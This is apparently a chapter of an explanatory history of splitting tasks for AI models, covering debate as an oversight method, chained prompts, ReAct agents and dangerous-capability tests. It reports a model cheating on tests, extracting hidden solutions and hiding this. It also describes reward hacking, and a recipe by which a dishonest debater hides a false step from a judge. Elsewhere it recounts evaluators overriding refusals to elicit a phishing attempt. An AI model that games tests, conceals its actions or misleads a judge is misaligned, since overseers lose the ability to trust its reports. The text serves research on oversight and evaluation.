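Reppert and colleagues always had access to the correct answers and used them to decide which step to fix. Their results therefore show that developers can improve the steps of a divided task when they can check the outcome, but iterated amplification was meant for tasks where they can't check it.

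### Obfuscated arguments

When the right answers aren't known, a supervisor has to trust a large argument after checking only part of it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is one way to choose which part to check. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, break their arguments into smaller claims, and follow one disputed claim down to a point that a person can judge. This works if the honest debater can always find the opponent's mistake.

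In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems before judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and shifts in the meaning of a word, but not the *obfuscated argument*. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, very few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

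Take the false claim that 8,633 is prime. An honest debater can refute it without finding a factor. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the number can't be prime. The dishonest debater replies with an argument in two parts:

```
No number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633.     (true)
No number from 47 to 92 divides 8,633.    (false: 89 × 97 = 8,633)
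```

Together, the two parts would prove the claim, since a composite number of this size must have a factor between 2 and 92. The honest debater knows that one part is false, but the remainder of 7,020 doesn't show which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two, and so on down to single numbers. Only 1 of the 91 possible factors exposes the error, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

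Anyone could check all 91 entries here, but the list for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, would have more than 10³⁰⁸. A quick test still shows that RSA-2048 is composite, but no known method finds the factors of such a number efficiently on an ordinary computer.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might learn to distrust this argument because it so obviously depends on a hard search. They also gave a more general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each of them in a similar way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 statements is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has less than a 5% chance of finding it.

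An honest argument can be as long as a flawed one and depend on as many steps. A dishonest opponent can then say truthfully that they can't point to the error, and insist that there must be one. The judge sees much the same exchange whether the argument is honest or flawed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

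They built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so they did not know how often the tactic succeeds. The discussion under their post extends the problem to iterated amplification, where a person might divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Nobody can always tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

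Requiring debaters to write out every step would expose the flaw in an argument, but only if the full argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person can follow may be far too long for the AI to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim is divided next. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

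The prover's reward in each round is

```
ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (z − p)
```

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the probability the estimator gave the current claim, and *s* is −1 if the prover called it too high, +1 if too low and 0 if about right. To find *z*, the program draws answers to the new subclaims at random, using the estimator's own probabilities. It sets *z* to 1 if those answers support the claim and to 0 if they don't. An estimator that first gives a claim 90%, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 40%, will on average lose to a prover who said "too high". In the last round, the person's judgment replaces *z*. The number *k* counts down to zero, so later rounds carry larger rewards when ρ is above 1. A further small reward at the start depends on whether the prover's answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

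Suppose the prover claims that a huge composite number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Each subclaim is that one range contains no factor. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, on the grounds that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. If a judge settled one subclaim immediately, a prover who called the 90% too low would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero. To do better, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

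The proof that honesty wins assumes that the honest prover can answer every subquestion in its argument and that the person's final judgment is correct. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator plays close to its best response to the prover.

The most restrictive assumption is *stability*. It requires that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, since an error in one random step breaks it. An honest prover with only an unstable argument may lose, so the protocol gives up some true conclusions, but the estimator can still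 defeat false arguments.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so each claim can have only a few. But training needs far fewer debates than it would if the debate followed subclaims at random. With five rounds, five subclaims in each and a ρ of 2, useful feedback takes on the order of 32 debates instead of 3,125. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any one.

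The main theorem in the first version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition.

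### Tests with trained models, 2026

The first attempt to train models under these rules failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models stood in for the human judge. In up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned to match the judge's verdicts and the prover learned to earn rewards, but the pair settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed nothing useful.

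Guan and Hou argue that small scale was not the only cause, and that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in training. Their argument is plausible, but a model with a billion parameters is a poor test of it. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. The theory also allows the estimator more computation than the prover, but here both started as the same model.

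Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues to the judge unopposed. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only if the judge was already fairly capable. Both results support having an opponent criticise an answer, but neither shows that workers who each see only a fragment of a hard problem can solve or check it.

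### Which tasks divided well

Tasks divided well when the answer was in a few places and a worker could recognise it without reading the rest of the document. For example, a paragraph that mentions a placebo means much the same on its own as it does in the full paper. Combining workers' reports on many paragraphs is also fairly stable, because one misread paragraph need not change the result. Much of the benefit, though, came from fitting long documents into short context windows, so models that can take in several novels at once probably gain less from dividing tasks this way.

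Splitting the task worked moderately well for book summaries. Repeated summarising kept the main events but often lost themes and the significance of small details. Splitting did worst when the meaning of a part depended on the whole, as with the irony in Ebert's film reviews, or when a conclusion depended on every step of a long argument being right. It also helps little when an expert's confidence comes from experience that they can't break into steps a layperson could check.

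Designing a transit system involves all three difficulties. The experiments with people, books and papers all relied on known answers or on someone who had read the whole text, so none showed that splitting a task works when nobody can check the result.

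## From chained prompts to tools and the agent loop, 2021 to 2023

While Ought and OpenAI were testing whether hard tasks can be split up, other researchers were splitting up easy ones, mainly to get better answers rather than to find a way to supervise AI. The language models of 2021 could write fluent prose and short programs, but they often got long sums and simple word problems wrong. Researchers tried to fix this by putting solved examples in prompts, chaining calls to the model, letting it request tools, and running it in a loop until a task was done.

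### Prompting a model to work in steps

GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was partly because a model has a fixed amount of computation for producing an answer, however hard the problem. They trained models to write intermediate results before the answer, in what they called a *scratchpad*. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The written digits store the state of the calculation, so later steps can use them.

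*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a similar effect without training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved word problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out, and large models imitated the pattern. To find out why this helped, they tried prompts that made the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than an ordinary prompt, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters (weights) mostly did worse with chains of thought, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

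A scaffold can also run the same prompt many times and keep the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called *self-consistency*, using 40 chains of thought generated with some randomness. It works when correct chains reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do, and it requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to its output made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

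*Least-to-most prompting* explicitly divides a problem into simpler subproblems. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which one call lists the subproblems and later calls solve them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model finds "ke" for the first two words and then adds "g". The permutation puzzles of 2018 had the same structure, but least-to-most prompting uses a few examples in the prompt instead of training.

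The table gives one prominent result for each method.

| Method | Model | Test | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | A Google model with 137 billion parameters | Evaluating polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Chain of thought | PaLM 540B | GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 56.5%, with one chain of thought | 74.4% |
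| Least-to-most | code-davinci-002 | SCAN, turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into lists of actions | 16.2%, with a chain of thought | 99.7% |

These figures are out of date, as current models can do much harder mathematics than GSM8K. The SCAN result also depended heavily on human preparation. Zhou and colleagues chose examples meant to cover every kind of phrase in the commands, and a short program expanded the model's output into the final list of actions.

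None of the four methods checks that a step follows from the one before. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about scratchpads, which preserve the state of a calculation but do not validate the steps between states.

### Chains of calls

*AI Chains* (2021) proposed *chaining*, in which each step of a task gets its own model call and the output of one step becomes the input of the next. It defined eight basic operations for the steps, which sort inputs, draw information from the model or reorganise text. In a study with 20 participants, one of two raters preferred the chained results 85% of the time and the other 80%.

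Participants in that study used chains, and the next question was whether people could build their own. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a visual editor for building them. Each step is a box, called a node, and lines between the boxes show where each output goes. In the paper, "scaffolds" means the help that the editor gives to people who write chains. One example is a chatbot that answers questions about music.

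| Kind of node | What it does | Examples from the music chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Calls the language model to write something or to sort inputs | Decide whether a message is about music; list artists in a genre |
| Helper | Converts, filters or ranks outputs | Split a numbered list into separate names; screen out toxic text |
| Communication | Takes in data, calls an outside service or lets a user edit an intermediate result | Query YouTube |

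Wu, Jiang and colleagues developed the editor over three months with two software engineers and three designers, who ran into three difficulties. First, a language model can do so many things that it was hard to know what to ask of it, and its free-form text often needed converting before the next step could use it. Second, the form of the output was unstable. Editing a prompt could make the model return a numbered list instead of a short phrase, which could cause later steps to fail. Third, there were *cascading errors*, in which one poor output spoils everything that depends on it.

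The editor helps with cascading errors by letting users test a node separately, look at every intermediate output, and correct one by hand before it goes any further. Four Google employees tried it, and all of them built working chains, averaging 5.5 nodes. One chain wrote a story by producing an outline and then expanding each point in a separate call. The story began with a character called Morris, who hates eating flies, and ended by suggesting that nothing tasted as good as flies. As with OpenAI's book summaries, each call had access to too little of the whole. Wu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants, who chose their own tasks, may have picked ones that were easy to divide.

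*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) gave ordinary code a larger role. Its program keeps track of the whole task and shows the model only what it needs for the current step, so instructions for different steps can't interfere with one another. The underlying model, OPT-175B, was poor at following instructions, but within the program it answered questions such as whether members of the rock band The Police could make lawful arrests, using Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with many irrelevant ones.

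They first asked models directly whether a given paragraph was relevant to a question. The four methods they tried were right between 53% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program instead placed each paragraph before the question and measured the probability OPT assigned to the question's wording. Out of 100 paragraphs, this method ranked the relevant one first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. OPT doesn't have access to these probabilities, so no prompt could have produced the same ranking.

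The program then built its reasoning one sentence at a time, trying a different paragraph as background for each candidate sentence and extending the most promising chain. It improved on chain-of-thought prompting by 6.4%. The parts of such a program that ordinary code handles are reliable, but someone has to know a good procedure for the task and write it down in advance.

### ReAct and the agent loop

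The designer of a chain decides its steps, whereas in an agent loop the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt was enough to make a large model work this way. The name combines "reason" and "act".

In their experiments on factual questions, the model could request three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, `lookup` finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and `finish` submits an answer. The prompt contained up to six examples that people had written, each alternating between a thought, an action and an observation. One of them asks which of two magazines started first, and runs roughly like this:

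| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need the starting dates of both magazines, beginning with *Arthur's Magazine*. | `search[Arthur's Magazine]` | An American literary periodical, published from 1844 to 1846 |
| It started in 1844. Next I need the date for *First for Women*. | `search[First for Women]` | A women's magazine that started in 1989 |
| 1844 is before 1989. | `finish[Arthur's Magazine]` | None, because the loop ends |

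For a new question, the model writes the thought and the action, and the scaffold supplies the observation, just as the calculator scaffold supplied its result. ReAct adds thoughts by letting the model choose from A ∪ L, where A is the set of available actions and L is the set of all possible texts. A thought is a choice from L that changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it stays in the context and can guide the next action.

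Yao and colleagues compared several prompts for PaLM 540B on two benchmarks. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims to confirm or refute.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no actions | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions, no thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and self-consistency | 35.1% | 64.6% |

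Thoughts improved the choice of actions on both benchmarks, but access to Wikipedia did not help on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read samples of the transcripts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of its failures. The combinations did better because the scaffold could switch methods, for instance by taking a vote among chains of thought when ReAct ran out of steps.

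ReAct had larger gains on tasks that required many actions. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained for those tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The cause of these gains is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts for tasks such as ALFWorld and found that performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, rather than on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make results worse. The criticism concerns how well prompted models of that period could plan. The basic loop works with any model that can choose a sensible next action, however it learned to do so.

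### Training a model to use tools

Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning could teach smaller models to use ReAct. The smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with simpler ones. But after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts, the version with 8 billion parameters did better than the version with 62 billion did with any prompting method tested.

OpenAI had already trained a model to use a tool in 2021. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, answered open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. It issued commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, then wrote an answer that cited them. It first learned by imitating people who used the same browser. As with OpenAI's book summaries, a second model learned to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model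 scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The citations made supervision easier because evaluators could compare an answer with its sources instead of researching the question from scratch. But judges may not notice when evidence is missing, as Ought found with film reviews.

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in February 2023, needed far fewer human demonstrations. They gave a model with 6.7 billion parameters a few examples of each of five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. The model then inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept a call only if

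```
L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ
```

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow. L⁺ is its value when the model's input includes the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its values with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much the result must lower L for the call to stay. For example, the result of a division helps the model predict a percentage that comes next in the text, so the call stays. Fine-tuning on the text with the remaining calls taught the model when to use each tool.

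On ASDiv, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times as large. But the researchers had collected the calls for each tool separately, so Toolformer did not learn to pass the result of one tool to another. Unlike WebGPT and ReAct, it also could not try a different search after seeing poor results.

A developer can add or change a prompted tool just by editing the prompt. Training costs more but makes the model's behaviour less dependent on the examples in the prompt. Current systems usually combine the two by training the model to request tools in general and describing the available ones in the prompt.

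### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and followed instructions better than earlier models. Within weeks, two hobby projects put it in loops meant to run with little or no human help.

BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a short program that managed a to-do list. A user gave it an objective and a first task, and it then repeated four steps:

1. It took the first task off the list and called the model to do it, adding related results from earlier tasks to the prompt.
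2. It saved the result in a database that could find texts with similar meanings.
3. It called the model again to suggest new tasks in light of the result.
4. It called the model a third time to put the list in order.

The first version had no test for whether it had met the objective, so it could go on adding tasks indefinitely.

Auto-GPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, was closer to ReAct. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. On each turn GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web, writing a file, running code or starting another copy of the model. The scaffold ran the command and returned the result. By default the user had to approve every command, but a "continuous" mode removed that requirement.

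In the spring of 2023, enthusiasts expected such agents to do market research, write software or run small businesses, and Auto-GPT soon became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some people saw these agents as an early form of general AI, as the name BabyAGI suggests, although Nakajima's program did little more than maintain a list.

The agents seldom finished long tasks. They repeated searches, wandered into side tasks and lost track of what they had already done. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which a few web pages could fill, and retrieving old notes by similarity did not reliably return the relevant ones. Each step took several seconds and cost money, so an agent that repeated itself wasted both. Yao and colleagues had reported similar repetition and unhelpful searches on questions that took at most seven steps.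 Auto-GPT attempted much longer tasks, usually without a dependable way to tell whether a step had succeeded.

### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are so much harder than short ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds only 36% of the time:

```
0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
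```

Now suppose that a perfect check follows each step, and the scaffold tries a failed step once more. A step fails only if both attempts are wrong, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 95%:

```
(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ = 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95
```

Real checks are less accurate. They pass some wrong outputs and reject some right ones, and a second attempt can turn a right output into a wrong one. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, and let *a* be the accuracy of the check on both right and wrong outputs. If the scaffold accepts the second attempt without another check, a step succeeds with probability

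```
p × a + [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a] × p
```

The first term is the chance that the first attempt is right and passes. The term in brackets is the chance that the first attempt is rejected, rightly or wrongly, and the final *p* is the chance that the second attempt is right. With *p* at 95%, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy of the check | One step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
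| 50%, no better than a coin toss | 95.0% | 36% |
| 61.6% | 96.1% | 45% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 79% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 93% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

The 61.6% figure is the best result Schlag and colleagues got when they asked a model directly whether a paragraph was relevant. Judging relevance is only one kind of check, and current models are much better judges, but the table shows that a weak check helps little.

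A second attempt also helps less than the formula assumes, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misread the instructions the first time, it will probably misread them again. If the check catches every error but the second attempt corrects only half of them, all 20 steps succeed 60% of the time instead of 95%. When the same model does the checking, it may share the misunderstanding and approve the error.

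Many steps produce nothing definite to check. A program can test whether code runs or a file exists, but it can't easily determine whether an agent has opened the most useful web page or chosen a sensible subtask. A poor choice may become apparent only many steps later, if at all.

Zhou and colleagues' last-letter experiment measured how accuracy falls with list length. If each word added the same independent risk of error, accuracy on 12-word lists would be the cube of accuracy on 4-word lists.

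| Method | 4 words | 12 words, predicted | 12 words, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.2% | 60% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 83% | 74.0% |

Both methods did worse than predicted, so each word became more likely to cause an error as the lists grew. Most of the errors in least-to-most prompting came from dropping or repeating a letter when joining the pieces, a mistake ordinary code would not make.

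On other tasks the calculation underestimates the chance of success, because many mistakes do little harm and an agent that receives an error message can often fix the problem. Small gains in a model's reliability per step also have a large effect over many steps. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%, with no change to the scaffold. The loops of 2023 could therefore become useful later largely because the models inside them improved.

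### The model as a processor

By the spring of 2023, people who built these systems were comparing them to ordinary computers. In this comparison, the language model is the processor, which carries out one operation at a time, and the context window is working memory. A database of saved texts is the disk, which has more room but slower access. Tools are the connections to a printer or a network, and the scaffold is the program that chooses the next operation. Summarising a paragraph is a single operation, and a recursive book summariser is a program made of many of them.

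The analogy explains why the same few parts keep reappearing. A processor with little working memory needs somewhere to store data and a program to move it in and out, whether the data is numbers or English sentences. The analogy also suggests that the same scaffold could run on different models, as software runs on different chips, though developers often tuned their prompts to the quirks of one model.

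The analogy is limited because a language model's operations differ from a processor's in reliability, speed and range. An instruction to add two numbers has one correct result, and a processor almost never gets it wrong. A request for a summary has many acceptable results of varying quality, and the same model may return different ones on different runs, sometimes even at settings meant to remove randomness. Programmers can build large programs from small ones because they can rely on the parts, and the calculation above shows how failures compound when each part fails one time in twenty. Language models were also far slower. GPT-4 took about a second to write a short passage, and a processor performs billions of operations in that time. But a language model accepts almost any instruction that can be expressed in words, whereas a processor accepts only a fixed set.

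Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can simulate any computer if it has unlimited external memory. Without such memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input is a *finite automaton*, a machine that has finitely many states and can't run every algorithm.

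Schuurmans added a memory and a short loop. The loop fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in stored values, calls the model, and saves any new values it finds in the output. One of these values determines the next prompt. The loop ends when the next instruction is `halt`. The code that reads and writes the prompts uses only simple pattern matching, so that the result doesn't depend on computing power hidden in the scaffold.

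The prompts make this system imitate a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move along the tape and the next state. In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B. One state does the same thing for either symbol, so 29 rules cover all 30 combinations.

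Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 prompts with randomness turned off, and every output was correct. Since no other prompt can occur, each step of the system matches a step of the Turing machine, so the system correctly simulates the machine for any number of steps.

The result has little bearing on whether such a system is useful. The model only has to choose between two lines of text depending on whether a symbol is 0 or 1, which is trivial for ordinary code. Even this took effort in 2023. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results with if-then-else instructions. The simulation is also extremely slow, since each call to a very large model moves the machine by one position on the tape.

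The proof requires the model to answer every call correctly, which can be checked by testing all 29 prompts. An agent that reads web pages receives prompts that nobody has tested, and its errors compound. The proof also assumes that someone has written the program for the universal machine to run, whereas Auto-GPT had to work out its own procedure as it went along.

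## Scaffolds in tests for dangerous capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders built Auto-GPT and BabyAGI around GPT-4 within weeks of its release by OpenAI. Anyone with access to a model can give it new tools or a better loop after its release, so even a thorough test of the bare model beforehand may understate what users will get from it. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon or break into computers, because a low score may lead the developer to release the model with few safeguards.

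*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do, by prompting, scaffolding or training. Too little of this effort is called *under-elicitation*. A success proves that a system built on the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, ran one of the earliest studies of this kind. Its authors included Barnes and Christiano, who had worked together on debate. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked how close agents were to *autonomous replication and adaptation*. An agent with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed.

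The team built four agents, all of which used a loop like ReAct's, and gave each of them one attempt at 12 tasks.

| Agent | Underlying model | What the scaffold offered | Tasks completed | Partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4 as released in March 2023 | Running commands and recording thoughts | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | A pre-release GPT-4 | The same, plus subagents and a web browser | 1 | 1 |
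| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4 as released | The same, plus subagents and a web browser | 4 | 0 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | The same, plus subagents and a web browser | 2 | 0 |

Every agent completed the easiest task, finding a password in a file system. Some placed a phone call through an online service or looked up a figure on Wikipedia. None set up a usable Bitcoin wallet, counted the dogs in a photograph or got a small language model running on a rented server.

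One of the hardest tasks was to use a fake email to steal the login details of a Harvard student who had agreed to take part. GPT-4-delegate took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong button on a web-hosting site. In another task, Claude-assistant had to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It tested its solution with a command that would have ended its run if the real scaffold had been on the same machine.

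The released version of GPT-4 completed four tasks with the larger scaffold and two with the simple one. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages. This is weak evidence that the larger scaffold helped, because each task was attempted only once and the team had developed its browser partly on one of the two extra tasks. The model mattered too. The pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task with almost the same scaffold as the larger one, though it also had a smaller context window.

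Refusals also made it harder to elicit the models' capabilities. When a model wrote "I cannot complete this task", a human overseer replaced the sentence with a statement that the model would make a plan, and the model usually carried on. The phishing attempt needed ten such replacements.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from replicating on their own, but that the study did not establish an upper limit on what the models could do. Few people had yet worked on scaffolds, so rapid improvement seemed plausible, especially since whether a model repeats itself or invents facts can depend on how a scaffold presents a question. The researchers advised developers to consider the most powerful agents that anyone might build from a planned model. They thought their tests gave little assurance about a next generation of models, trained with perhaps a hundred times the effective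 computing power, unless developers also ran tests during training.

The results are now out of date. METR has since adopted a measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

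### How METR tests agents in 2026

Most of METR's measurements use two general scaffolds. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, runs several extra copies of the model before each action, with an adviser to suggest a strategy, several actors to propose actions, and several raters to compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

Sceptics asked whether products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which engineers have spent far more effort on, would do better. In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, then recalculated the results on many random resamplings of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product had a clear advantage. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely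 changed its result.

People mostly use these products interactively, which may explain why they gave no advantage in tests that run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. An evaluator who used one scaffold for every model could therefore underestimate what some of them can do.

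Cheating has since become a larger problem than the choice of scaffold. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts, and considers none of the figures reliable. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

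In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now considers a developer's internal incidents and whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, as well as what a model can do in a test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Evaluators who want to allow for future scaffolds need some idea of how much a scaffold can add. Ten percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test are not the same improvement, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

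```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

Here C is the computation used to train a model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the improvement. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises performance on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would.

Their main example of a scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, which explores several possible actions at each step and returns to the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computation to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. Each answer took about 80 times as much computation with LATS, which could try five actions at each of eight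 steps and called the model twice for each action.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; no significant gain on translation | About the same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
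| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on general science questions; over 67 on harder mathematics | About the same |

Davidson and colleagues use "scaffolding" only for programs that organise a model's reasoning or connect several copies of the model, and they count tools, prompts and methods of choosing among solutions separately. When an improvement needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people can improve a leading model than can train one.

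The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results that other researchers had published, often for only two sizes of model. On HotpotQA, for example, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. If every tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is

```
10^(39/15) ≈ 400
```

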